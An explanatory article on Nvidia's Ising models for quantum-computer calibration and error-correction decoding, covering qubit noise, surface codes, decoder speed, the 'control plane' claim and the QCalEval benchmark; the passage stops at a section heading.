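# Nvidia's hybrid quantum-GPU strategy and the Ising models for controlling quantum computers

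## What does a quantum computer need from conventional computers?

A quantum computer processes information in qubits, physical systems such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom whose quantum behaviour the machine can control. For some problems in chemistry, materials science and cryptography, it should need far fewer steps than any conventional computer. The quantum processor relies on racks of ordinary electronics and computers to control the qubits, read them out and correct their errors. Nvidia, best known for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that power AI, supplies this surrounding equipment but makes no quantum processors. Its products include a fast link between GPUs and quantum hardware, programming software and, since April 2026, the open AI models named Ising, described at launch in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils Ising AI models for quantum error correction and calibration*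 (2026).

### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two, and the states of several qubits can become linked so that none can be fully described without the others. A program changes these states with gates, short operations on one or two qubits at a time. Measuring a qubit produces an ordinary 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition, so an operator cannot read the data partway through a program to check that they are intact.

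Heat, stray fields, material defects and slightly wrong control signals all disturb a qubit. Engineers call these disturbances noise. Noise can swap a qubit's 0 and 1 (a bit flip) or reverse the sign between the two parts of its superposition (a phase flip, which has no counterpart in an ordinary bit). *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) describes a 105-qubit superconducting chip on which a qubit kept its energy for 68 microseconds on average. The paper puts the failure rate of the best two-qubit gates on large processors at about one in a thousand, and the rate that many applications need at less than one in ten billion. Error rates can be higher on other hardware. On the 66-qubit chip described in *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), single-qubit gates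 failed less than 0.4% of the time, and imperfect control alone added more than 0.5% to the error of the average two-qubit gate.

If each operation fails with probability ε, a program of N operations runs without a fault with probability (1 − ε)^N. *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues, 2025) notes that this probability falls sharply once N exceeds 1/ε. With a failure probability of one in a thousand, a program of 1,000 operations runs without a fault 37% of the time, and a program of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 3.7 billion Toffoli gates, each built from several simpler gates.

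### Pulses, drift and calibration

Conventional computers do three jobs for the quantum processor, at very different speeds. They shape control pulses on a scale of nanoseconds, identify errors within microseconds (on the fastest hardware), and calibrate the processor over minutes to days.

On a superconducting chip, a gate is an electrical pulse with an exact frequency, strength and shape. Chen and colleagues put the length of a two-qubit gate at roughly 30 to 50 nanoseconds. The controllers that produce these pulses usually contain FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Caldwell and colleagues give the typical clock rate of these FPGAs as 250 MHz, or one tick every 4 nanoseconds. Every pulse has to start on the right tick. General-purpose processors, including GPUs, do not offer this kind of timing, so dedicated electronics do this job.

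Calibration finds the settings for those pulses. For a single qubit, technicians or software measure its frequency, tune the pulse shape and adjust the readout. Wu and colleagues report that the full set can take 30 minutes, so calibrating 100 qubits one after another would take about 50 hours. Calibrating many qubits at once saves time, but only up to a point, because signals meant for one part of the chip leak into another. On their 66-qubit chip, the team could calibrate all single-qubit gates together with almost no loss. Two-qubit gates calibrated together had to be at least four steps apart on the chip's grid of connections; at two steps, the average control error rose from 0.54% to 0.91%. The speed-up levelled off at about 29-fold for single-qubit calibrations and 20-fold for two-qubit ones. The remaining time went largely to conventional overhead, namely preparing pulses, communicating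 with instruments, collecting data and fitting curves.

The settings then become less accurate over time. *ReloQate* (Poster, Chadwick and Baker, 2026) attributes this drift mainly to microscopic defects in the chip material, whose frequencies wander into those of the qubits. Fluctuating laboratory equipment also contributes, and a cosmic ray can disturb the qubits near where it hits for up to several hours. Some changes build up over hours and others happen within seconds. Wu and colleagues tracked 26 qubits and 36 couplers (the adjustable links between qubits) for about two days, updating the qubit frequencies and one phase setting of the two-qubit gates every hour and the other settings every six hours. Drift in the coupling strength of two-qubit gates had the largest effect, with a typical hour's drift using up nearly 7% of the error they would tolerate in such a gate. For the least sensitive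 settings, the share was a few thousandths of a per cent.

How often a processor needs recalibrating is less clear than these figures suggest. Google Quantum AI and collaborators ran error-corrected qubits 16 times over 15 hours and recalibrated after every fourth run, yet the runs just after a recalibration were not appreciably better than those just before. But *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites measurements on hardware from the American company Rigetti, in which leaving one two-qubit gate uncalibrated for eight hours more than doubled the error rate of a small error-corrected qubit. Poster and colleagues note that calibration often takes hours, during which the qubits can't be used for computation, and a useful program may itself run for hours. One option is to correct a few settings continuously. *Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026)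 describes a routine that runs inside the FPGA controller and kept gate errors below those of a baseline without such corrections for six hours.

### How a surface code finds errors

Good calibration brings the physical error rate down to about one in a thousand. To reach one in ten billion, designers rely on quantum error correction, which spreads one unit of quantum information over many physical qubits that together form a single logical qubit. The most studied scheme is the surface code, which lays the qubits out on a flat grid and requires interactions only between neighbours.

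In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) operated a small patch of this code with 17 qubits. Nine data qubits in a three-by-three square hold the logical state. Eight check qubits sit between and around them, each connected to two or four data qubits. In every round, the check qubits interact with their neighbouring data qubits, and the electronics then measure only the check qubits. Each measurement yields one bit. For four of the checks, that bit gives the parity of the neighbouring data qubits, meaning whether an even or an odd number of them are 1. The other four make the equivalent comparison for phase. The measurements don't reveal the value of any individual data qubit, so the superposition survives. The pattern of check results is called the syndrome.

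A bit flip on the data qubit in the centre of the square changes the results of two parity checks, while a flip on a corner qubit changes only one. The decoder, a conventional program, has to infer the errors from the changed checks, but different errors can change the same checks. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, a flip on a corner and a flip on one of its neighbours may change the same single check, and either correction restores the same logical state. However, three flips in a line from one edge of the patch to the opposite edge change the logical qubit without changing any check. Two flips on that line therefore produce the same syndrome as one flip on the third qubit. The decoder chooses the single flip as the likelier explanation and flips the third qubit to correct it, which completes the line and changes the logical qubit.

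The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit unnoticed. A code of distance 3 can correct any one error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three. Larger distances need more qubits. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (Yan, Li and Du, 2026) uses a layout in which a patch has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, or 97 in all at distance 7. The check measurements can also be wrong, so one odd result may reflect only a faulty measurement. Decoders therefore process about d rounds together. At distance 7, seven rounds of 48 check results make a block of 336 bits.

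A larger patch can correct more errors, but it also contains more parts that fail. Which effect wins depends on the physical error rate p. To a good approximation,

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p_th is the threshold. Each increase of the distance by two multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th. Chamberland, Olle and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes*, put the threshold at about 0.7% in the usual noise model, in which every step of the check circuit can fail at random; other authors round it to 1%. With p at 0.35%, each step up in distance halves the logical error rate. With p at 0.07% it falls tenfold per step. At 1.4%, twice the threshold, enlarging the patch doubles the errors.

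Google Quantum AI and collaborators measured a 2.14-fold reduction in the error rate per step and reached 0.143% per round at distance 7. In October 2026 the trapped-ion company Quantinuum achieved much better results with a related scheme, the color code. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a twelvefold reduction per step and about five errors per million rounds at distance 7, though the second figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs. If both trends continued, reaching one error in ten billion would take distance 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit at Google's 2024 rate of improvement, and distance 17 and about 430 physical qubits at Quantinuum's. These extrapolations assume that no new kind of error appears at lower error rates, but in Google's tests of a simpler code, bursts of errors of unknown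 origin occurred about once an hour and kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion.

These figures are for storing a logical qubit, and computing with one is harder. A Chinese team has run three logical gates on distance-3 surface-code patches, and 王 (2026), in *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑*, gives the average fidelity of the two-qubit gate as 0.643. According to simulations in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), all three gates would improve clearly with larger patches if physical error rates were halved.

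### Why a slow decoder stalls the machine

The harm done by a late answer from the decoder depends on what the program does next. Clifford gates, a large class of operations, turn bit and phase flips into other combinations of bit and phase flips, so the control computer can leave a known error in place, keep track of it, and adjust the final readings. While a program runs only Clifford gates, or when an experiment just stores a qubit, a slow decoder only delays the result.

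Clifford gates alone give no advantage, however, because a conventional computer can simulate them efficiently. Useful programs need at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate. A bit flip that passes through a T gate becomes a superposition of two different errors, which a simple record of flips cannot represent. *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* (Skoric, Browne and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, in which the machine uses up a specially prepared extra qubit, measures a logical qubit, and applies a corrective gate if the outcome calls for one. The outcome is reliable only after the decoder has processed the syndrome data it depends on, so the next T gate has to wait until then.

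Waiting creates more work, because an idle logical qubit still needs protection and each new round of check measurements joins the queue. The physicist Barbara Terhal worked out the consequence in *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* (2013). If f is the rate at which syndrome data arrive divided by the rate at which the decoder processes them, a wait of length Δ produces data that take f × Δ to process. The next wait is therefore f times as long, and the k-th wait is f^(k−1) times as long as the first.

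If rounds arrive every microsecond and the decoder needs two microseconds for each, f = 2. If ten rounds are still undecoded when the program reaches its first T gate, clearing them takes 20 microseconds, during which 20 new rounds arrive. Those take 40 microseconds to decode at the next T gate, and the 40 rounds that arrive meanwhile take 80 at the one after. After ten doublings, the wait is 1,024 times as long, or about 20 milliseconds. After forty, a single wait would last more than eight months, even ignoring the rounds that accumulate between gates. *Practical Quantum Computing* (2020) applied the same factor of two to a circuit with 686 T gates and calculated a running time far beyond the age of the universe. When f is below 1, the decoder clears rounds faster than they arrive, so the waits don't grow exponentially.

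So the decoder first needs enough throughput, the number of rounds it can process per second. This is separate from latency, the time until a particular answer is ready. Google's real-time decoder for a distance-5 patch had an average latency of 63 microseconds, or about 57 rounds, and still kept up with the chip for a million rounds. Extra hardware can raise throughput. Skoric and colleagues split the syndrome data into overlapping windows and decode many of them in parallel. With enough processors, the backlog disappears, and each T gate waits roughly twice the decoding time of one window, however many T gates came before it.

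That remaining wait still lengthens the program, and the logical qubit runs a small risk of error in every idle round. A decoder that is usually fast can also cause long delays. Chen and colleagues give the example of one that typically takes 200 nanoseconds but sometimes 50 microseconds, which holds up everything that depends on its answer. In the 17-qubit experiment of Yang and colleagues, the decoder accounted for only 124 of the 550 nanoseconds between the end of a measurement pulse and the start of the correcting pulse. Most of the rest went on sampling the measurement signal and on delays elsewhere in the electronics.

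### Superconducting chips, trapped ions and neutral atoms

The microsecond deadline applies to superconducting chips. Trapped-ion machines, which hold charged atoms in electric fields, and neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in focused laser light, work much more slowly. The figures below come mainly from Chen and colleagues, but the round time for ions is from *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on GPU decoding.

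| | Superconducting chips | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of checks | about 1 microsecond | up to a few milliseconds | about 1 millisecond |
| How long a qubit keeps its state | 30–100 microseconds | 1–10 seconds | 1–10 seconds |
| Rounds to decode per second | about 1 million | up to about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| What limits the speed | gates, measurement and reset | measuring, moving and recooling ions | moving atoms and imaging them |

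Lavasani and colleagues found that neural-network decoders taking a few hundred microseconds per round were about ten times faster than Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers required. The same decoders would be far too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

For neutral atoms, much of the delay comes before decoding, because a camera has to photograph the atoms to see which are glowing. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*, measured 0.76 milliseconds from the end of the camera's exposure to a finished answer for a distance-7 patch. Reading the image off the camera chip and preparing it took more than half of that time, while moving the data to the GPU and back took under 3 microseconds. A faster camera could therefore save as much time as a faster decoder. The decoder in this test worked on simulated errors, and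 its answers did not yet control real atoms.

Slower rounds give the decoder more time but make the program take longer. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a neutral-atom computer with 1-millisecond rounds would need about 97 days to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. With rounds ten times longer, it would take years. Calibration and control would have to keep working for that whole time. The decoder may also use the extra time, because machines that can move their atoms are good candidates for denser codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same hardware and take longer to decode.

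## What is Ising, and what does it mean to call AI the control plane?

Ising takes on two of the three jobs that conventional computers do for a quantum processor: calibrating it and finding its errors. Nvidia left the third, shaping the control pulses, to other equipment. When the company released the first models on 14 April 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described AI as the control plane and operating system of quantum machines. Both terms have fairly settled meanings in computing, so we can compare his description with what the models do.

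### What Nvidia released in April 2026

On its developer site, Nvidia defines Ising as "a model family, training framework, and cookbook" for building and deploying AI in quantum computing. The cookbook is a set of worked examples with code. At launch the family had three models, one for calibration and two for decoding.

Ising Calibration 1 is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nvidia built it from Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *NVIDIA Ising* (Ivezic, 2026). Calibration experiments usually end in a plot, which a physicist uses to judge whether the measurement worked and choose the next step. Nvidia trained the model to make the same judgements from an image of the plot. The training data was based on contributions from makers of superconducting,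 trapped-ion, neutral-atom and other quantum hardware.

The two decoding models are much smaller, with about 912,000 and 1.79 million parameters, according to Nvidia's launch post, *NVIDIA Ising Introduces AI-Powered Workflows*. Both are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over a grid of data, in this case the two dimensions of the chip plus time. The smaller one, called Fast, has fewer layers and runs faster. The larger one, called Accurate, can correct longer chains of errors. The models are pre-decoders, which remove local errors and pass what remains to a global decoder such as the open-source program PyMatching. Nvidia's press release (2026) describes the models themselves as faster and more accurate than PyMatching, but the launch post makes clear that Nvidia compared PyMatching alone with PyMatching behind an Ising model.

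Nvidia also published material for adapting the models. A hardware maker can describe the noise on its processor, and the decoder training framework then generates simulated errors and trains a new pre-decoder on them. For calibration, the release included recipes for further training, an example agent, and QCalEval, a benchmark built from real quantum-computer results. Users can run everything on their own machines, which matters to companies that keep their measurement data secret.

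Nvidia named Ising after a simple model of magnetism that Wilhelm Lenz and his student Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s. The model is a row or grid of tiny arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Nvidia's press release credits it with simplifying the study of complex physical systems. Nvidia's products take only their name from the model, although Campus Technology's *Nvidia Unveils 'Ising' Quantum AI Model* (2026) describes them as "based on" it, probably because engineers often write optimisation problems in the same form.

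### Releases since April

The first addition, which Quantum Computing Report (2026) covered on 13 July, was a decoder for color codes, the family of error-correcting codes that Quantinuum used in its October experiment. According to Nvidia's *NVIDIA Ising Decoding Cuts Color Code Logical Error Rates by Over 300x*, color codes need more physical qubits than surface codes to store information equally well, but they make some logical gates easier. They are also much harder to decode, which is why researchers had largely set them aside. The new model, Ising Decoder ColorCode 1 Fast, has about 2.9 million parameters. Like the surface-code decoders, it simplifies the syndrome before an existing open-source decoder, Chromobius, finishes the decoding, as The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Says AI Decoder Achieved up to 347 X Cut* (2026) explains.

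Nvidia followed with Ising Calibration 1.5 by early September. The new version has 31 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's post about it. It makes better use of examples from related experiments, and a compressed version fits on a single GPU or on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

Nvidia's quantum announcements in the autumn were mostly about products other than Ising. A 21 October overview of the company's open models, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), listed Ising without a new version number and reported on two users. The Finnish company IQM was calibrating its processors with Ising, and the American company SEEQC was combining it with its own digital link for fast error correction. The summary of Nvidia's 1 December announcement of new open models covers language, finance, robotics and health care, but does not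 mention Ising.

On 14 September, Nvidia introduced CUDA-Q Logical, an addition to its quantum programming software. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's CUDA-Q Logical Layer Is Staking a Quantum Claim* describes it as an orchestration layer for building applications for error-corrected machines. On 16 November, Nvidia released a decoding algorithm, TCBP-JOBS, as part of CUDA-Q. On 1 December, it announced an error-correction result on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips designed to run AI models with very short delays. *Run Low-Latency Quantum Workloads on NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (Nvidia, 2026) described the rack's decoders a day later. They use belief propagation rather than Ising models. Belief propagation is a much older technique that passes probability estimates back and forth between the checks and the errors that could have changed them.

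### Control planes and operating systems

In the April press release, Huang said that making quantum computing practical requires AI. "With Ising, AI becomes the control plane — the operating system of quantum machines", he continued, and he said the result would be "scalable and reliable quantum-GPU systems". The release doesn't define "control plane" or "operating system". Sam Stanwyck, who manages Nvidia's quantum products, made the same comparison in an article reposted on longform.social, but in the future tense, saying that AI will be the control plane or operating system.

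"Control plane" comes from networking. A router's data plane forwards each packet towards its destination, millions of times a second, by looking up the next stop in a table. Its control plane exchanges information with other routers, works out the best routes and writes the table. If a cable breaks, the control plane changes the table, and the data plane uses the new entries. Cloud engineers use the term in much the same way. In a cluster of servers, the control plane assigns programs to machines and starts a replacement when one fails, while the programs themselves run outside the control plane. In both settings, the control plane has the authority to change the configuration without a person approving each change.

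An operating system, such as Linux or Windows, manages a single computer. It divides processor time and memory among programs, runs the attached devices, stops programs from interfering with one another and deals with crashes. Programs normally reach the hardware only through it. "Control plane" and "operating system" are therefore not synonyms, although Huang's phrasing suggests they are. A router's control plane is a set of programs that usually run on top of an operating system.

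A quantum computer's operating system would have to schedule jobs, allocate qubits, configure the hardware, deliver pulses to the qubits on time and handle faults. A control plane could leave the pulses to other equipment, but it would need the authority to configure the hardware and respond to faults. The table compares these duties with what Ising does. It lists fault handling as two duties because a flipped qubit and a broken component need different responses.

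| Duty | Ising's part | What or who completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs | none | scheduling software and a conventional processor |
| Allocating qubits | can advise on which qubits work | a compiler or a person |
| Configuring hardware | advises | an agent, other control software or a person |
| Issuing pulses | none | FPGA-based controllers |
| Correcting qubit errors | does the first stage of decoding | a global decoder and the control system |
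| Dealing with faulty equipment | can help to identify the fault | control software or a person |

### Scheduling, qubits and pulses

Ising has no scheduler, which a shared quantum computer needs to decide whose program runs next and when to stop for recalibration. Each program also needs a conventional processor to step through its instructions and act on measurement results. In December, Nvidia published a diagram of its vision for a future machine alongside its Groq work. Even there, a CPU directs the program flow, not AI. A GPU learns the quantum processor's noise and calibrates the processor, the Groq chips decode, and a separate control system operates the quantum processor. CUDA-Q, including its new orchestration layer, is closer to an operating system in this respect than Ising.

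Allocating qubits means choosing which physical qubits a program will use. A compiler normally does this, but it needs to know which qubits work, and Ising can supply that information. For example, the Australian company Diraq makes qubits from single electrons held in silicon. Before it can use a chip, it has to find the voltages that trap the electrons properly. Its engineers measure charge stability maps, images showing how the number of trapped electrons changes with voltage. Ising Calibration analyses these maps and identifies the functional qubits, so the team doesn't have to label the images by hand.

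Ising cannot produce the pulses itself, since a language model with tens of billions of parameters typically takes seconds to write an answer. The pulses come from FPGA-based controllers made by specialist companies. One of them, the Israeli firm Quantum Machines, has connected its OPX1000 controller to Nvidia's CUDA-Q decoders through NVQLink, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026). The connection lets a GPU take part in error correction, but the controller still drives the qubits.

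### Errors and faults

Ising's output feeds into the running machine most directly in decoding. A pre-decoder processes syndrome data while the program runs, without a person or agent in between, but a global decoder still has to complete the decoding.

Decoding probably doesn't belong to a control plane. It repeats in every round and handles the data that the machine is processing, much as a router's data plane handles every packet. Conventional computers have a close equivalent in error-correcting memory, where a circuit repairs a flipped bit without waiting for the operating system. Engineers would not call that circuit a control plane. By the usual meaning of the term, only the calibration half of Ising might count as one.

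A decoder can't repair equipment faults such as a dead qubit or a failing amplifier. Q-CTRL, an Australian company that makes software for controlling quantum hardware, sees a possible use for Ising Calibration in detecting them. Guilmart and Shih (2026), in *Beyond the "Big Model"*, suggest training it on the quirks of a customer's hardware so that it can spot anomalies in the measurements. In April this was still a plan, in which Q-CTRL's software would determine the response.

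### The model and the agent

Ising Calibration produces text, so it can describe a plot, assess whether a fitted curve is good enough and recommend the next measurement, but it cannot change the quantum computer's settings itself. Calibration therefore also requires an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and can operate other software. The press release mentions this division of labour only briefly.

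In rough outline, Nvidia's example starts with a person giving the agent a workflow, the sequence of experiments for bringing up or retuning a processor. The agent runs an experiment through the laboratory's control software and passes the resulting plot to the model, which assesses it. The agent then repeats the measurement, changes a setting or moves on, until the processor meets the specifications the person set. The claim that Ising cuts calibration from days to hours applies to the agent and model together, as Tom's Hardware makes clear, and some of the gain presumably comes from automating the steps between one plot and the next.

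The agent does not have to use Ising, because Nvidia's published blueprint for version 1.5 also supports other models, including large ones that companies offer through the cloud. The agent can also come from another company. Nvidia's launch post mentions partners who ran the workflow through general coding agents such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. In those setups, the other company's product is authorized to change the hardware, and Ising interprets the plots for it.

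Several companies have built such systems. Aegiq, a British maker of photonic quantum computers (which use particles of light as qubits), runs the model on a DGX Spark inside an agent-based system, according to The Quantum Insider's *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (2026). On the day of the launch, IQM announced that its agents would calibrate many qubits in parallel (Ur Rehman, *IQM Introduces AI-Based Calibration for Scalable Quantum Systems*, 2026). On 1 December, Atom Computing, which builds neutral-atom machines, announced an Ising-based calibration agent with a 15-fold performance gain. 凤凰网's report of that announcement doesn't specify whether the gain was in speed or something else.

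Q-CTRL plans a different division of work, in which Ising interprets complex data and passes the result to Q-CTRL's decision framework, which has physical laws and known sources of error built into it. The framework chooses the next step, and FPGA-based controllers carry it out. Guilmart and Shih are wary of giving a large general-purpose model all the data and controls. They argue that there is little training data on how operators respond when quantum hardware malfunctions, so such a model would be unpredictable, expensive to run and very hard to debug. Q-CTRL sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this argument. But it is also an Nvidia partner that wants to use Ising, which makes its reluctance to put a model in charge more telling.

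### A change in practice or a slogan?

Calibration is the main reason to take Huang's phrase seriously. According to Nvidia's product page for Ising, calibration currently relies on a mix of human intervention and simple algorithms, which is too slow for machines with many more qubits. If an agent can read the results, choose new settings and apply them without human approval, it does for a quantum processor roughly what a control plane does for a network. Quantum Computing Report describes the launch as part of an industry-wide move towards AI-driven control, and the systems at IQM, Aegiq and Atom Computing fit that description.

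Automatic calibration does not require a large AI model. The FPGA routine described earlier adjusts some settings within milliseconds. Q-CTRL also reports that its own software, before the Ising integration, calibrated a 21-qubit superconducting chip from scratch in a few hours with no human help. The median fidelity of the single-qubit gates reached 0.9988, and the software revived a qubit that the human operators had given up on. Q-CTRL calls its approach AI too, but the software makes decisions using a fixed framework of physics and control theory, and uses AI only for narrower tasks of interpreting data. Nvidia also chose a conventional algorithm, belief propagation, for decoding on its newest hardware. A quantum computer needs a great deal of conventional computing to run, as the analyst Jack Gold told Techstrong.it, but AI models don't necessarily have to do most of it.

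Other commentators read the phrase mainly as a statement of commercial ambition. Analytics Drift calls it a positioning statement rather than a technical description. In "The Control Plane Play", Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, argues that Nvidia wants to become the layer of conventional computing beneath every quantum processor. On his account, the "operating system" would be Nvidia's whole platform of GPUs, links and software, and the free models would attract users to it. This reading fits the evidence better than a literal one, because CUDA-Q, NVQLink and partners' controllers cover most of the functions that Ising lacks.

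"Control plane" is still a reasonable name for a calibration agent that has permission to change a processor's settings, and Ising Calibration can serve as one replaceable part of such an agent. "Operating system" greatly overstates what the models do. Nvidia isn't the only one to use that term. Guilmart and Shih title the last section of their post "Building the intelligent operating systems for quantum utility", but they mean Q-CTRL's software, which Ising helps to interpret the data.

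## How does Ising Calibration read a quantum processor, and how well?

Ising Calibration interprets the plots that calibration experiments produce. The Rabi experiment, one of the simplest, finds the pulse that flips a qubit from 0 to 1. The controller prepares the qubit in 0, applies a pulse at the qubit's frequency and measures the result. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, then does the same with a slightly longer pulse. The software plots the fraction of 1s against the pulse length. As the pulse gets longer, the qubit goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, then to 1 again, so the points form a wave that flattens as noise builds up. The first peak marks the pulse length that flips the qubit, and a pulse half as long puts it in an equal superposition of 0 and 1.

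### How a curve fit fails silently

Software normally finds the first peak by fitting a curve to the points. For a Rabi experiment, it assumes that

P(t) = B − A e^(−t/τ) cos(2πft),

where P(t) is the fraction of 1s after a pulse of length t, f is the frequency of the wave, τ is the time it takes to fade, and A and B set its height and midpoint. The software adjusts these four numbers until the curve passes as close to the points as possible. The flip pulse then has length 1/(2f). To check the fit, the software calculates a score such as R², which is 1 if the curve passes through every point and 0 if it does no better than a flat line. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, describe an automated system that saves a new setting only if R² is above 0.9. For Rabi experiments, the system also requires at least ten points per oscillation.

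A fit can meet both conditions and still be wrong. Suppose a qubit goes to 1 and back every 22 nanoseconds, but the software tests pulse lengths 20 nanoseconds apart. The points form a smooth wave with a period of 220 nanoseconds. R² is close to 1, each oscillation has 11 points, and the software saves a flip pulse of 110 nanoseconds. That pulse takes the qubit through five full cycles and leaves it at 0. The plot would look fine to a physicist too, so only a measurement with finer steps would reveal the mistake.

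Other failures are obvious from the plot. A Ramsey experiment, which measures a qubit's frequency with two pulses separated by a varying delay, should also give a fading wave. If the signal contains two nearby frequencies, the wave swells and shrinks repeatedly, an effect called beating. A single-frequency curve cannot fit this signal, but the software still returns a frequency. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that curve fitting assumes the model is correct and gives no warning when it isn't. Programmers can add rules only for the failures they anticipate.

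The alternative is to give the plot to a vision-language model trained on many kinds of failed measurement. Every laboratory already produces plots, whatever its hardware and software, so one model could in principle serve all of them. But a plot holds less information than the numbers behind it. In *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (2026), an agent calibrated simulated chips equally well with or without plots when it received numerical summaries such as R². Without those summaries, the plots helped considerably. A plot-reading model is therefore most useful where a laboratory's software lacks good numerical checks.

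### k-agents, the forerunner

*Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes k-agents, an early agent system for calibration that researchers at Oxford, Toronto and elsewhere built and tested on a superconducting chip. Shuxiang Cao and Zijian Zhang, the paper's joint first authors, later worked on QCalEval at Nvidia.

With k-agents, a scientist describes a procedure in ordinary language, much as in a manual for a new student. An execution agent, driven by a language model, splits the procedure into stages, each with one experiment and a rule for choosing the next stage. Translation agents turn each stage's instruction into code for the laboratory's instruments. Inspection agents check the resulting plot against written criteria and example images, then write a short report. The execution agent applies the rule to the report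 to decide whether to move on, repeat the experiment with different settings or return to an earlier stage. Because it works on one stage at a time, it doesn't need the full history of the experiment in its prompt, and it can run for hours.

The team used three neighbouring qubits on a 16-qubit chip. In the first test, they deliberately moved a qubit's settings away from their best values. The agent's first Ramsey measurement captured too few oscillations to give a frequency, so the agent repeated it over a longer time. It then corrected the pulse settings and measured the quality of the gate. In the second test, the agent searched for the drive frequency and strength of a two-qubit gate. It found working settings within three hours and a limit of 100 experiments. Running the language model cost less than $5. Finally, the agent used the calibrated gates to prepare an entangled state of all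 three qubits.

These tests showed that an agent could save labour, but not that it could save time. The model took a few seconds to inspect each plot, which Cao and colleagues say is longer than a person takes. It wrote code faster than a person, however, and they judged its overall efficiency to be comparable to a person's. They also found that the model inspected plots much more accurately when it was given examples.

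### How Nvidia trained Ising Calibration 1

The Qwen model that Nvidia started from, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has a "mixture of experts" design, which means it uses only some of its parameters, about 3 billion out of 35 billion, to process each token (a word or part of a word). This makes it faster than a similar model that uses all 35 billion for every token, but all of them still have to fit in memory.

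All the training plots came from simulations. Nvidia studied its partners' measurements and wrote simulators that produce plots in the same formats, including plots of failed experiments. Because the simulator sets the true frequency or decay rate, the correct answer to each question is known in advance. A larger Qwen model then rewrote these answers in the style of an expert. The model card, NVIDIA's *ising calibration 1 35b a3b*, lists 72,500 entries in total.

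Fine-tuning had two phases. The model first trained on 23,800 questions that came with labelled example plots. It then trained on 48,700 questions without examples, at half the learning rate to preserve more of what it had learned in the first phase. Nvidia left the model's image-processing part unchanged, so training affected how the model interprets visual features, not how it detects them.

Nvidia chose the order of the training phases through trials on a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. It trained this model on nine kinds of experiment and tested it on others the model had not seen. Of five recipes, training with examples first and then on questions without examples worked best, raising the average score by 8.6 points, from 53.6 to 62.2. These trials are also the best guide to how Ising might handle an unfamiliar experiment. The final model gained 19.2 points over its base,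 but its training included simulated plots of every kind of experiment in the benchmark. It did not train on the benchmark's own images. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and test questions differ, but a laboratory with unusual experiments should probably expect less than the final model's benchmark score.

### What QCalEval tests

No standard test of this skill existed, so Nvidia and its partners wrote one, called QCalEval. Its 243 samples, each with one or more plots, come from 22 families of experiments, such as Rabi and Ramsey. They cover 87 scenario types, most of which are ways an experiment can go wrong. According to the paper, 198 samples concern superconducting qubits, 30 neutral atoms and 15 electrons floating on liquid helium. None concern trapped ions. Only 57 samples are real quantum-computer outputs and the other 186 are simulated, although Nvidia's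 launch post describes the benchmark as containing real outputs.

Every sample comes with six questions. The table gives the "zero-shot" scores, meaning without example plots, of three of the 18 models in the paper. For every question except the first, the models received a written description of the experiment and of what success looks like.

| Question | How it is scored | Untuned Qwen | Ising Calibration 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
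|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the plot show? | half exact match, half checklist | 86.8 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Which of four general outcomes is this? | exact match | 39.9 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
| What does the result imply, and what should follow? | checklist | 45.7 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Is the fitted curve reliable, unreliable or absent? | exact match | 52.7 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| What are the values of the physical parameters? | match within a tolerance | 57.8 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
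| Did the experiment succeed, and if not, what went wrong? | exact match | 50.6 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| **Mean** | | **55.5** | **74.7** | **72.3** |

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers that needed a checklist, and the benchmark averages their scores. The same models had also expanded the experts' short notes into full reference answers. Experts then checked the cases where the models disagreed and a random sample of the rest. The benchmark also tested both models, which is a weakness in its design. However, any bias would probably favour GPT and Gemini, so it is unlikely to explain Ising's lead.

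### Ising's lead without examples

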